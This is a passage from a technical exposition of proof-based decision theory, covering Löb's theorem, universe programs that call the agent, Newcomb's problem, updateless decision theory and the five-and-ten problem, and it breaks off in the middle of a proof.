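# Universe programs that call the agent: proof-based decision theory and the five-and-ten problem

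## Programs that refer to themselves, provability and Löb's theorem

Proof-based decision theory models a choice with computer programs. The whole situation, including the agent making the choice, is a program U() that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. U() calls a smaller program A(), the agent, and uses what A() returns. The agent has the source code of both programs and picks its action by searching for mathematical proofs of what follows from its own output. The subject developed from 2009 onwards, mostly in posts on the discussion site LessWrong and in papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its aim is to work out what "the best action" means for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about.

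The usual small example is a choice between five dollars and ten:

```
def U():
    if A() == 10: return 10
    if A() == 5:  return 5
```

Taking the ten is obviously right. But A() is deterministic and has the source code of both programs, and whether it returns 5 or 10 is as settled as the thousandth digit of π. If it returns 5, no run of the same code returns 10, so it is unclear what "if A() had returned 10, U() would have returned 10" could refer to. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, ask what actions such a procedure "could have taken", given that it will select exactly one, and how to construct the world in which it selects another.

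The usual ways of working out what an action would lead to fail when the universe program U() calls the agent A(). *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts the agent with someone playing a video game. The player is outside the game, which is a function from button presses to pictures, and can consider what any press would produce. The agent can't do the same with U(), because U() takes no input. Conditional probability also fails once the agent is certain of its own behaviour, because the probability of an outcome given an action of probability zero is 0/0. The agent can't run U() to see the result either, because U() would call A(), which would run U() again, without end.

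The remaining option is to reason about the text of the programs without running them. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, proposed a way to do this in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010). The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form A()=a → U()=u and takes the action with the highest u it has found. The central question of the subject is whether an agent should rely on such sentences to choose its action, and the answer depends on a few facts of logic.

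### A program that contains its own text

It looks at first as if no program could contain its own source code, since the copy would have to contain a copy, and so on. Programmers get round this with a trick they call quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Two lines of Python are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string s is a template with one slot, written %r. The second line fills the slot with the quoted text of s itself and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, so the output is exactly the two lines above. Instead of printing the result, a program can store it in a variable and use it in other ways, for example by searching for proofs about it. An agent can store the text of U(), which includes the agent's own text, in the same way.

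Logic has a counterpart, the diagonal lemma. For any property of sentences that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B that is provably equivalent to "B has this property". B can be constructed explicitly, like the two lines of Python, without any special axiom.

### What Peano arithmetic can prove about a program

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It consists of a few axioms for addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Its formulas are only about numbers, but a fixed code can turn any text into a number. A finished run of a program is a finite list of states, which can be written as text and so coded as a number too. "A() returns 5" therefore becomes the arithmetical claim that some number codes a run of A's source code ending in the output 5.

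If an ordinary program halts and returns 5, PA proves that it does, because one can write out the whole run and check it line by line, though the proof may be as long as the run. So for any agent that finishes its computation, PA proves which action it takes and that it does not take the other. Much of the trouble in this subject starts with these proofs. By contrast, PA proves only some of the true claims that a program never halts.

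Proofs are also text, so PA can express facts about its own proofs. □P is the sentence "there is a number that codes a proof of P from the axioms of PA". Schwarz warns in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* that the notation is slightly misleading, because □P contains the code number of P rather than P itself. Logicians write PA ⊢ P for the claim, made from outside PA, that PA proves P. This claim is distinct from □P, which is a sentence of arithmetic.

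Three facts called the derivability conditions connect the two. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version in 1939, and the logician Martin Löb later simplified it.

- D1. If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P.
- D2. PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3. PA ⊢ □P → □□P.

D1 holds because a proof is a finite object and PA can check it. D2 holds because a proof of P → Q followed by a proof of P becomes a proof of Q when Q is added as the last line. D3 is D1 carried out inside PA, and Schwarz estimates that the full argument takes about a dozen pages. The conditions do not include PA ⊢ □P → P, where □P → P means that P is true if PA proves it, because PA does not prove this for most P.

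That fourth principle would express soundness. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it does not prove a contradiction (⊥). A sound theory is consistent, since no contradiction is true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. An exercise in Schwarz's book gives an example: add to PA the axiom □⊥, "PA proves a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency (¬□⊥), so the enlarged theory is consistent too. But it is unsound, because the new axiom is false. The theory proves that some number codes a proof of a contradiction, yet for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, it proves that this number does not. An agent that reasoned in this theory would never derive a contradiction, but it would be mistaken about which programs halt.

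Even people who work on these problems sometimes confuse unsoundness with inconsistency. Slepnev's later post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) considers an agent that returns 1 although its theory has proved A()≠1. Slepnev first wrote that this would make the theory inconsistent, and changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. The theory is unsound because it proves a false statement, but it would be inconsistent only if it also proved A()=1.

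### Implication with a false antecedent

The arrow in A()=a → U()=u is what logicians call material implication. P → Q is false in one case only, when P is true and Q is false. Slepnev, in *AI cooperation in practice*, writes it as a function of two truth values: if the first is true, return the second; otherwise return true. P and Q need have nothing to do with each other. If A() in fact returns 5, all of these are true:

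- A()=10 → U()=10
- A()=10 → U()=0
- A()=10 → U()=1,000,000

A comment under Slepnev's 2010 post shows that true conditionals can lead an agent to a bad choice. Suppose a universe pays 1000 if the agent returns 1 and 5 otherwise, and the agent relies on a module that assigns 99% probability to "A()=1 → U()=1" and 99% to "A()=2 → U()=5". The agent compares 1 with 5, returns 2 and collects 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first because its antecedent is false, yet the agent receives 995 less than if it had returned 1. Because truth is not a strong enough requirement, the proof-based agent relies on conditionals it can prove.

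Provability is a stricter requirement, but it has the same weakness. If PA proves ¬P, it also proves P → Q for every Q, a principle known as explosion. A proof that A()≠10 therefore yields a proof of A()=10 → U()=0. Conversely, if PA proves that one action leads to two different utilities, it also proves that the agent does not take that action. For example, if PA proves both A()=10 → U()=10 and A()=10 → U()=0, it also proves A()≠10, because U() returns only one number.

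### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that asserts its own provability, so that PA proves H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Gödel's famous sentence asserts its own *un*provability, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, it is unprovable and therefore true. Henkin's sentence looks as if it could go either way: if provable it is true, if unprovable it is false, and neither case is absurd. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that H is provable, and at a referee's suggestion stated the result in a general form:

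> If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

People who use PA believe □P → P (if PA proves P, then P) for every P, which means they believe PA is sound. Yudkowsky (2020), in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, describes this belief as scientific induction from PA having always been right so far, and asks whether PA could prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only for those P that it already proves.

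To prove the theorem, suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "if S is provable, then P", so PA ⊢ S ↔ (□S → P). PA then proves the following.

1. S → (□S → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. □(S → (□S → P)), from 1 by D1.
3. □S → □(□S → P), from 2 by D2.
4. □S → (□□S → □P), from 3 by D2 again.
5. □S → □□S, which is D3.
6. □S → □P, from 4 and 5.
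7. □P → P, the supposition.
8. □S → P, from 6 and 7.
9. S, because line 8 is just what S is equivalent to.
10. □S, from 9 by D1.
11. P, from 8 and 10.

The first six lines show that a proof of S would yield a proof of P. The argument uses the supposition only once, at line 7, to get from a proof of P to P itself. By then it has derived S without assuming it, and the remaining lines derive P.

Löb added a version of the argument in plain English, also at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then so is A". If B is true, A follows. That is what B asserts, so B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A may be. This reasoning is a paradox when it concerns truth, but it is harmless in PA, which has a formula for "provable" but none for "true". The paradox takes the step from "S is true" to S for granted, whereas Löb's theorem applies only if □P → P is provable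 for the particular P.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is ⊥. "PA is consistent" is ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so by Löb's theorem a theory that proved its own consistency would also prove ⊥. PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P. Provability logic, the modal logic of the box, takes this formula as its main axiom.

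### The program that returns 1 if it can prove that it returns 1

LaVictoire (2015) explains in *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* that Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, appears in many papers about artificial agents because it illustrates the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. The simplest example is a puzzle that Slepnev posed on LessWrong.

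```
def A():
    if some proof of length at most N shows that A() == 1:
        return 1
    return 0
```

N is some enormous number. Two outcomes seem to fit the code equally well. Either there is a proof, and the program finds it and returns 1, as proved, or there is no proof and the program returns 0.

Only the first story is right. Let P be the sentence "A()=1", and suppose for now that there is no limit N. By the program's code, if P has a proof, the search will find it and the program will return 1. PA proves this implication, so PA ⊢ □P → P, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ P. So the search finds a proof of P and the program returns 1.

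The limit complicates this, because D1 and D3 replace a proof by a longer one. Slepnev's solution repeats the steps of Löb's proof with a length limit on each use of "provable", and these limits, n1 to n6, grow quickly. If a sentence has a proof of length n1, that fact has a proof within the somewhat larger limit n2, and so on. The step corresponding to line 10, near the end, is delicate because the argument has by then produced a proof of the self-referring sentence, and n1 must be large enough to hold that proof. All the limits fit below N if N is large enough. Finally, Slepnev appeals to soundness. The argument shows that the proof system proves "A()=1", so if the system proves only truths, the program does return 1.

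The solution also covers a longer program, which looks for a proof that it returns 1, then for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and returns 0 if it finds none. This program returns 1 as well, and 1 is favoured over 2 only because it comes earlier in the code. The proof that it returns 1 exists because the program is built to act on such a proof if it finds one, and a different proof would exist if the program were built to act on that one instead. An agent that chooses by proof search also acts on proofs about its own output, which is how a valid proof can lead it to take the five dollars.

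### The halting oracle

Slepnev's later post calls the limit N a magic constant because nothing in the universe program determines its value. Simply removing the limit does not work, because the search will never end if the proof it is looking for does not exist, and stopping at the first conditional found may mean stopping at a worthless one.

Many of the papers and posts therefore give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly tells whether any given program halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no ordinary program can do this. To find out whether P is provable, the agent needs to ask the oracle only one question. It writes a program that goes through all possible proofs in order and stops when it reaches a proof of P, then asks whether this program halts. An agent that uses an oracle is no longer an ordinary program, but we can still reason about it in PA because,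 as Fallenstein (2015) points out in *From halting oracles to modal logic*, "this program halts and returns a" can still be expressed in arithmetic when the program may consult an oracle.

A better reason than convenience for using the oracle is that PA in general cannot work out what the agent will do if the agent's action depends on a "no" answer. A "no" means that some sentence has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that even one sentence is unprovable would prove PA consistent, which PA cannot do. The agent is still deterministic, but in Slepnev's description, the oracle puts determinism just out of the formal system's reach. If PA cannot prove that the agent will not take an action, it cannot use such a proof and the principle of explosion to derive absurd consequences of taking that action.

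Nobody can build a halting oracle, so one may ask what results about oracle agents are worth. LaVictoire defends studying them as looking under the streetlight first, since theorems are easier to prove there. LaVictoire adds that Löb's theorem has a version for searches of limited length, under which the same effects appear once the limits are large enough. The program that returns 1 is one example. The agent's ignorance of its own action carries over less completely, because PA does prove what an agent with a limited search will do. The obvious proof retraces the search step by step and is too long for that search to reach, but a shorter one may exist.

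### Updateless decision theory

The idea of the universe as a program that runs the agent comes from updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai (2009) described in *Towards a New Decision Theory* without yet using the name. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code and a string X of memories and observations, and must output a string Y. The physical universe is a program that runs this algorithm as a subroutine. It may also run other, logically equivalent subroutines, and the choice of Y determines their output too. The algorithm returns the output that makes the programs it cares about run in the way it most prefers. The theory is "updateless" because the algorithm does not first use X to rule out universes that its observations exclude, as a Bayesian reasoner would. Instead, it does what the best overall policy, judged by its initial beliefs,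 prescribes for an agent that sees X. Dai assumed for the time being that a "mathematical intuition subroutine" could work out what would follow from each possible output, and left its workings open. Slepnev's search for proofs was an attempt to replace this subroutine with something exact.

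## Decision problems written as programs that call the agent

Slepnev's first example of a universe program was Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that philosophers have argued about since 1969. There are two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000, and box 2 holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box 2 alone or take both. A perfect predictor has already filled box 2, with the million if the prediction was that the agent would take box 2 alone, and with nothing otherwise. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, returning 1 means taking box 2 alone, returning 2 means taking both, and the whole problem fits in three lines:

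```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A() == 1 else (box1 + box2)
```

The first line fills box 1. The second is the predictor, which correctly predicts the agent's action by running the agent's program. The third contains the agent's choice and the payout. The code doesn't mark one call to A() as a prediction and the other as an act. In the story, the predictor and the agent may be in different rooms and act days apart, but the program runs the same computation in two places. U() has no variable for the agent's body or location, and it doesn't take the decision as input, because A() is part of its text.

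Both calls return the same number, since A() is deterministic. That rules out two of the four outcomes people usually discuss, $1,001,000 (both boxes, with box 2 full) and $0. The payoffs for the other two follow from the code of U(), without any knowledge of how A() works. If A()=1, then box2 is 1,000,000 and U() returns it. If A()=2, then box2 is 0 and U() returns 1,000. So PA proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000, and an agent that compares these two sentences takes box 2 alone. The traditional argument for taking both boxes is that the contents of box 2 are already fixed, so the other box adds $1,000 either way. In this program, gaining that $1,000 without changing the contents of box 2 would require the two calls to A() to return different values.

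A Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy works the same way. Two players each cooperate (1) or defect (2). Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With conventional payoffs from 0 to 3:

```
def U():
    me   = A()
    twin = A()
    if me == 1 and twin == 1: return 2
    if me == 1 and twin == 2: return 0
    if me == 2 and twin == 1: return 3
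    return 1
```

The lines that return 0 and 3 never take effect, because me and twin are always equal. PA proves A()=1 → U()=2 and A()=2 → U()=1, so cooperating gives the higher payoff. Swapping the two names changes nothing.

This easy result depends on the symmetry. The discussion under Slepnev's halting-oracle post treats the case with identical algorithms and identical payoffs as trivial, the case with different algorithms as moderately difficult, and the case with different payoffs as one nobody knew how to approach. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues later constructed agents that cooperate by proof without having identical source code (*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2014). Different payoffs are hard to express in this form because U() returns a single number, which can represent only one player's preferences.

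A() takes no input, so the agent has no observations. When a reader asked how to add them, Vladimir Nesov, who developed these ideas with Slepnev, suggested letting A() return a program with parameters. The agent then unconditionally chooses a single rule for what to do after each possible observation.

### An input or a subroutine

A more common way to set up a decision problem is to have the environment take the agent's actions as input. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, considers every program that takes these actions and returns observations and rewards, and it gives more weight to shorter programs. Similarly, Demski and Garrabrant's video-game player may have to consider every possible game, but never has to think about their own brain.

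Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, shows how an explicit input can mislead the agent. In the report's notation, with E for the environment, the example is this version of Newcomb's problem:

```
def E(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A2() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if action == 1 else (box1 + box2)
```

A2() is the predictor's program. It returns the same value as A() but need not resemble it in any other way. E takes the agent's output as its argument. An agent that treats E as a game notices that E(2) is larger than E(1) by 1,000 whatever A2() returns, and takes both boxes. A2() then returns 2 as well, box 2 is empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The code describes Newcomb's problem correctly, but the agent's decision affects the result through both the argument and A2(), and only the argument is labeled "action".

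Replacing A2() with "action" in E would give the right answer. But whoever wrote the problem would then have done the hard part for the agent, because people disagree about whether the prediction in Newcomb's problem should vary with the action. Nesov instead recommends defining U() as E(A()), treating it as a single program without marking where E ends and A begins, and leaving the agent to work out what depends on its decision.

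E(1) and E(2) are ordinary values that anyone can compute by running E twice, and they give a clear meaning to "what would happen if". Removing the input loses that clear meaning, because U() has only one value, and the agent can't even run U() to get it. In a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017), Fallenstein describes the resulting asymmetry, in which the universe may run the agent but the agent can only reason abstractly about the universe. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) goes further and allows the universe a more powerful oracle than the agent has, so that U() can return a utility even if the agent never halts.

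In exchange, the agent's decision can count wherever it makes a difference, including inside a predictor or a twin. Hypotheses about the world are also simpler. With an input channel, they need "bridge rules" that translate between physical states and the agent's inputs and outputs. According to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a post on agents that model themselves as part of physics, such a rule probably takes longer to describe than the laws of physics, though it is short compared with a description of the universe's state. That length is awkward for a theory like AIXI, which favours simple hypotheses because the world seems to follow simple laws.

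### Controlling a program whose output is already fixed

U() takes no input, even through its calls to A(). Nesov shows this by replacing each call with the code of A(), which takes no input either. The result is one long program with nothing that could serve as a control variable. Its output follows from its text, as 56 follows from 7 × 8. Nesov calls this a constant program and asks how an agent could control one.

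The answer starts from the difference between what is settled and what the agent knows. The value of U() is settled, but the agent usually can't derive it before deciding. Sentences such as A()=1 have an unusual property. The agent normally can't infer whether they are true, but it can make them true by returning 1. In Newcomb's problem it can prove this conjunction:

> (A()=1 → U()=1,000,000) and (A()=2 → U()=1,000)

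Nesov calls such a sentence a "moral argument", meaning that proving it justifies the agent in taking the action it supports. One half of the conjunction is true only because its antecedent is false. The other half has a true antecedent, so by returning 1 the agent also settles that U() returns 1,000,000. U() was always going to return that value, because A() was always a program that responds to this argument by returning 1. Nesov calls this relation "ambient control", because the agent acts through every part of the universe whose behaviour follows from its decision, rather than from a single location.

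"Control" has a clear meaning for someone outside the program, who can see where the agent ends and the rest of the universe begins. That person can write different agents into the same problem and compare what U() returns, as one of the comments under *What a reduction of "could" could look like* recommends. The agent has only the one program and a set of conditionals, all but one of which have false antecedents, so it can claim to control U() only to the extent that those conditionals are sound.

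For the same reason, the text of U() matters more than its value. A reader of Slepnev's post proposed that the function a program computes captures an agent's preferences better than the program itself, because many programs compute the same function. Nesov disagreed, replying that U() has no parameters and defines one constant, and that how it defines the constant is what matters. If the agent takes only box 2, the Newcomb program returns 1,000,000, and so does a program whose only line is "return 1000000". But taking both boxes provably leads to 1,000 in the Newcomb program, while every action provably leads to 1,000,000 in the one-line program, so the agent has nothing to decide there.

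### Finding copies by proof

Nesov also gives a version in which U() does not call A() at all:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A2() == 1 else 0
    return box2 if A3() == 1 else (box1 + box2)
```

A2() is again the predictor's program, and A3() is whatever program runs at the moment of choice. Suppose both are translations of A() into other programming languages. The agent knows its own code only as A(), and it can reason as follows.

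1. A2()=A() and A3()=A(), because the translations match the original step by step.
2. If A()=1, then A2()=1, so box2 is 1,000,000. Also A3()=1, so U() returns 1,000,000.
3. If A()=2, then A2()=2, so box2 is 0. Also A3()=2, so U() returns 1,000.

These are the same two conditionals as before, even though the agent's name appears nowhere in the text of U(). The argument depends on step 1, which has to prove A2()=A() without establishing what the two programs return. PA could also prove the equality by running both programs to the end and comparing the results, but that would reveal which action the agent takes. By explosion, PA could then prove any conditional about what happens if the agent takes the other action.

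Slepnev makes the same point about the universe as a whole. If someone scrambles the Newcomb program U() into a different program U'(), and PA proves the two equivalent, the agent can find a proof, work back to U() and choose correctly without being told where its copies are. Abram Demski, in another comment on cousin_it's post, counts this as one of the best features of the approach, because the agent treats any program provably equivalent to its own as a copy, with no extra machinery. This works only if the agent can prove the equivalence. If A2() always agrees with A() but the agent can't prove it, then from A()=1 it can derive only that U() returns whatever is in box 2.

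In simple cases, the agent could use a method that takes much less computation. It could replace every visible call to A() with a constant, run each resulting program, and choose the constant that gives the highest value. For the original Newcomb program, this takes two short runs, which return 1,000,000 for the constant 1 and 1,000 for the constant 2. Explosion can't interfere, because each run is an ordinary computation with no false assumption. In a comment on Slepnev's 2010 post, Fallenstein asked what the proof search adds to this method when the universe depends on the agent only through calls that are easy to identify.

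"Admittedly, not much," Slepnev answered, except that the agent will notice if the universe calls an A2() that provably returns the same value as A(). He added that the method was completely impractical anyway, and that he meant the post to show that perfect self-knowledge need not stop an agent from considering what it could do.

The exception matters more than this answer suggests. When the predictor runs A2() and the last line calls A(), substitution changes only the last line. For any fixed value of A2(), the constant 2 yields 1,000 more, so an agent that finishes the comparison takes both boxes. It never finishes if A2() is a plain rewriting of the substituting agent, because A2() begins by running the universe with constants in place of A(), which runs A2() again, and so on without end. In the version with A2() and A3(), there is no call to A() to replace. In a universe that responds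 only to the agent's output, substituting each possible policy for the agent would evaluate them all correctly. Benson-Tilsen still studies sentences about A() itself, because the aim is to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

### Extensional and transparent universes

To judge whether an agent has chosen well, one needs to know what the actions it did not take would have led to. Benson-Tilsen defines this by comparing different agents in the same universe. The universe becomes a template with a slot for an agent. A(U) is the action of agent A in universe U, and U(A) is the utility that results when A fills the slot. For one particular agent and universe, these are the familiar A() and U(). A universe is extensional (Benson-Tilsen's word is "behavioral") if any two agents A and B that choose the same action in it also get the same utility:

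> U(A) = U(B) whenever A(U) = B(U).

In an extensional universe, the agent's utility depends only on its output. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that returns 1 after a long search for proofs gets the million, and so does a program that consists of the line "return 1". Each action aᵢ, including those the agent does not take, therefore has a definite utility uᵢ, which any program that returns aᵢ would receive. A universe that rewarded agents for the length of their source code would not be extensional.

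The other definition concerns what the agent can find out. A universe is transparent if, for every action aᵢ:

> (A(U) = aᵢ ⟹ U(A) = uᵢ) ⟹ □[A(U) = aᵢ → U(A) = uᵢ]

The double arrows are part of our reasoning about the universe from outside, while the single arrow is part of a sentence of PA. If taking aᵢ leads to uᵢ, then PA proves the matching action conditional. An agent with a halting oracle can therefore find the right conditional for every action. But transparency doesn't stop PA from also proving a wrong conditional for the same action.

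A universe can be extensional without being transparent. With an oracle, one can write a universe that outputs 10 if the agent returns 10 and PA is consistent, and outputs 0 otherwise. This universe is extensional because it depends on the agent only through its output. It isn't transparent for the agent "return 10". PA proves that this agent returns 10, so if PA also proved that returning 10 implies an outcome of 10, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. Cousin_it's post describes fair problems with a condition that is close to transparency and doesn't mention other agents: every choice of action must logically imply some outcome, and the agent must be able to prove these implications.

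Comparing agents in a template works only if the slots are in the right places. Let A() be an agent that takes only box 2, and let the predictor run its copy, A2(). If the template has a slot only at the call to A(), putting "return 2" there doesn't change A2(). The predictor still fills box 2, so the template gives a utility of 1,001,000 for taking both boxes. PA can prove A2()=A(), so it proves that the utility is 1,000 instead. The template agrees with PA only if the predictor's program changes along with the agent's, so whoever writes the template must first find the copies. A commenter on the halting-oracle post makes the same point about replacing the agent by surgery, arguing that if we can find all the instances of A() in the world, we have already solved the problem.

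### What the programmer has to supply

The text of U() does not specify which numbers A() may return. In the Newcomb program at the start of this section, an agent that returned 3 would get 1,000. The same agent would get 1,000,000 in Slepnev's 2010 version, which tests whether the agent returned 2. In the five-and-ten program, returning 7 leads to no utility at all. The agent's designer has to put the list of possible actions in the agent program. Soares and Fallenstein note that evaluating actions requires a given set of actions and a way to formalise "the agent takes action a". The sentence A()=a meets only the second requirement.

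The utility function is also given as part of U(), so the code does not separate what happens in the world from how good it is. Slepnev's original email called the function utility() instead of world(). Nesov came to see the whole program as a statement of the agent's preferences, since it is a fixed computation of the quantity the agent tries to raise.

Finally, the agent has the complete source code of both the universe and itself. Slepnev requires this, along with determinism, in the slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*. His goal is to find the correct decision, however much computation the reasoning takes, and not to model human decisions or build efficient AI.

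No real agent knows the source code of its universe. Dai's original proposal already allowed for this by giving the agent a whole list of programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, with a utility function over their combined execution histories. If what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another, this reduces to a weight pᵢ and a utility function uᵢ for each program, and the agent tries to raise the sum

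> p₁·u₁(E₁) + p₂·u₂(E₂) + p₃·u₃(E₃) + …

where Eᵢ is the execution history of Pᵢ. The agent can ignore any program whose history doesn't depend on its output.

Demski suggests extending this to a prior over all programs as the universe, which resembles AIXI without the input channel. The sum now has infinitely many terms, so no program could finish computing it, but with bounded utilities it is still a definite number that one can reason about. The agent would search for a limited time for proofs that an action achieves at least a certain expected utility, then take the action with the highest proven lower bound. Demski adds that one must also specify utilities on programs, and that it is not obvious how.

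Specifying a utility function over universe programs is hard. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011) points out that we don't know the physics of our world, and that humans, or even paperclips, would probably be hard to pick out in the record of a physics program's run. An interface at least gives the agent observations, to which a designer can attach rewards. Without an interface, the designer has to specify how to find the things the utility function is about inside programs that may represent them in any way, which brings back much of the difficulty of bridge rules.

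The same post proposes a workaround using the universal prior, which assigns a probability to every finite string of bits and favors strings that short programs produce. The prior is a fixed mathematical object, but its definition covers all programs, including any that contain the agent, so the agent can control it as it controls U(). One could pick a string that describes a paperclip and ask the agent to make it more probable. The post predicts that such an agent would remake our world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible, and warns that a string chosen to stand for human happiness would still leave out much of what people value.

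A reader objected that a physical memory containing a string looks nothing like the string. Another replied that a fairly short program turns one into the other. The first reader doubted this because finding and reading the memory might take more information than describing both the universe and the string. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* also relies on short translations, but into a model of the world in terms of humans and their emotions, like those that brains inherit or acquire early. An agent with such a utility function would care about anything, in any program, that can be translated simply enough into those terms.

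## Choosing by proof search, and how a valid proof can select the worse action

In Slepnev's 2010 proposal, the agent goes through every proof up to a length limit N and remembers the highest utility it has seen:

```
def A():
    best_action, best_utility = 0, -infinity
    for each proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "A() == a implies U() == u" and u > best_utility:
            best_action, best_utility = a, u
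    return best_action
```

A reader of *What a reduction of "could" could look like* worried that two copies of this program would never finish a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would have to run the other. Slepnev replied that the agent runs neither U() nor itself. It only checks the finitely many texts of limited length, so its search must end. Slepnev suggested that the agent return zero or a random action if none of these texts proves a suitable sentence.

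In Newcomb's problem the search soon finds A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. Both follow from the text of U() alone, whatever A() does. We can call such conditionals natural. If they were the only ones, the agent would return 1 and take box 2 alone. But the search also covers a huge number of other proofs, and one of them might end in A()=2 → U()=5,000,000. If the agent returns 1, that sentence is true because its antecedent is false, so we need an argument to show that the agent won't find a proof of it.

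### Why the highest utility found is the one received

Suppose the search ends with action a and utility u as its best result. Then PA has proved A()=a → U()=u. The agent returns a, which makes the antecedent true. If PA is sound, the conditional is also true, so U() returns u. The agent therefore always receives exactly the highest utility it found in any conditional, though the other conditionals may have false antecedents.

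In Newcomb's problem, the search can find a proof of the natural conditional for taking one box, A()=1 → U()=1,000,000, so the agent receives at least 1,000,000, which it can only get by returning 1. A proof of A()=2 → U()=5,000,000 can't exist within the search limit, because the agent would act on it and receive 1,000, making a provable sentence false. The agent also chooses correctly in the five-and-ten problem, for the same reason. A()=10 → U()=10 has a short proof, so the agent receives at least 10 and therefore takes the ten.

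Slepnev also explained this in terms of contradictions. Suppose the agent returns 1, and PA has a proof of A()≠2 that is well shorter than N. By explosion, a few more lines prove A()=2 → U()=u for any u, say a billion. The search finds that proof too, so the agent returns 2, and PA would then have proved a false sentence. So the agent can't refute an action and then not take it, because refuting an action makes any payoff for it provable.

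This second argument assumes that the search continues long enough after the refutation. If the shortest proof of A()≠2 is only just within the limit, the extra lines don't fit, and the agent never reaches the absurd conditional that would have made it return 2. The same happens if the agent stops early for some other reason. This does no harm in the easy cases, where the agent still finds the natural conditional for the best action and receives the utility it states, but it matters when the proof of that conditional is too long to find.

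Suppose the agent finds proofs of A()=1 → U()=5 and A()=2 → U()=1000. It returns 2 and gets 1000, as proved. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post points out that nothing comparable shows that returning 1 would have brought 5, and doubts that this claim has a clear meaning beyond the existence of the proof. Another reader's reconstruction partly addresses this concern. If PA proved two different utilities for the losing action, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take that action. The agent would then find a proof that the action yields an arbitrarily high utility, and take it. So if each action has a natural conditional and the search limit is high enough, the agent finds only the natural conditionals.

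All this holds only for an agent that reasons about itself. Slepnev warned that an agent that evaluates another agent's options in this way "will fail miserably", and Soares and Fallenstein give an example. The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program being evaluated always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. An evaluator that looks for the action with the best provable outcome may therefore recommend Med, although High is better. An agent deciding for itself would have taken Med and made the proven statement false. The program returns Low whatever the evaluator finds, so the statement remains true and can mislead the evaluator.

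### Why the agent cannot use this argument on itself

The argument shows that Slepnev's agent returns 1 in Newcomb's problem. The agent knows its own source code, so it seems it should be able to follow the argument. If it did, it would prove A()=1, conclude A()≠2, derive that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars, and return 2.

A reader raised this question under Slepnev's post and then answered it. After the agent finds the two natural conditionals, it returns 1 only if no other proof gives a higher payoff for returning 2. We rule out such a proof by assuming that PA is sound, or at least consistent, but PA can't prove its own consistency. In the same discussion, a commenter describes an agent that has proved it will get 5 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. The agent can't conclude that it will cooperate, because it can't prove that PA is consistent, and if PA were inconsistent,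 the search might still find a proof that defecting yields 42.

For a fixed N, PA can still prove A()=1 by retracing the whole search, but that proof is far longer than N, so the agent never finds it. There can't be a much shorter proof either, because the agent would act on it and make its conclusion false.

Slepnev's agent is hard to predict from the inside because no single proof determines what it does; it may still find something better. Other versions of the agent lack this feature. One that searches without a limit and stops early may stop at what Slepnev calls a "silly" counterfactual in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. Its decision can then make that conditional true by making the antecedent false.

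### An agent that takes the five dollars

Demski and Garrabrant give an agent for which this happens. The universe is the usual one, which returns 10 if A() returns 10 and 5 if A() returns 5. The agent is as follows:

```
def A():
    for each proof of length at most N:
        if it proves "(A() == 5 implies U() == x) and
                      (A() == 10 implies U() == y)"
           for some x, y in {0, 5, 10} with x > y:
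            return 5
    return 10
```

Under this rule, the agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better. If N is large enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though one would expect no such proof to exist.

Let P be the sentence "(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)". PA proves the following.

1. A()=5 → U()=5. This is in the text of U().
2. A()=5 → A()≠10, because a program returns only one value.
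3. A()=5 → (A()=10 → U()=0), from 2 by explosion.
4. A()=5 → P, from 1 and 3.
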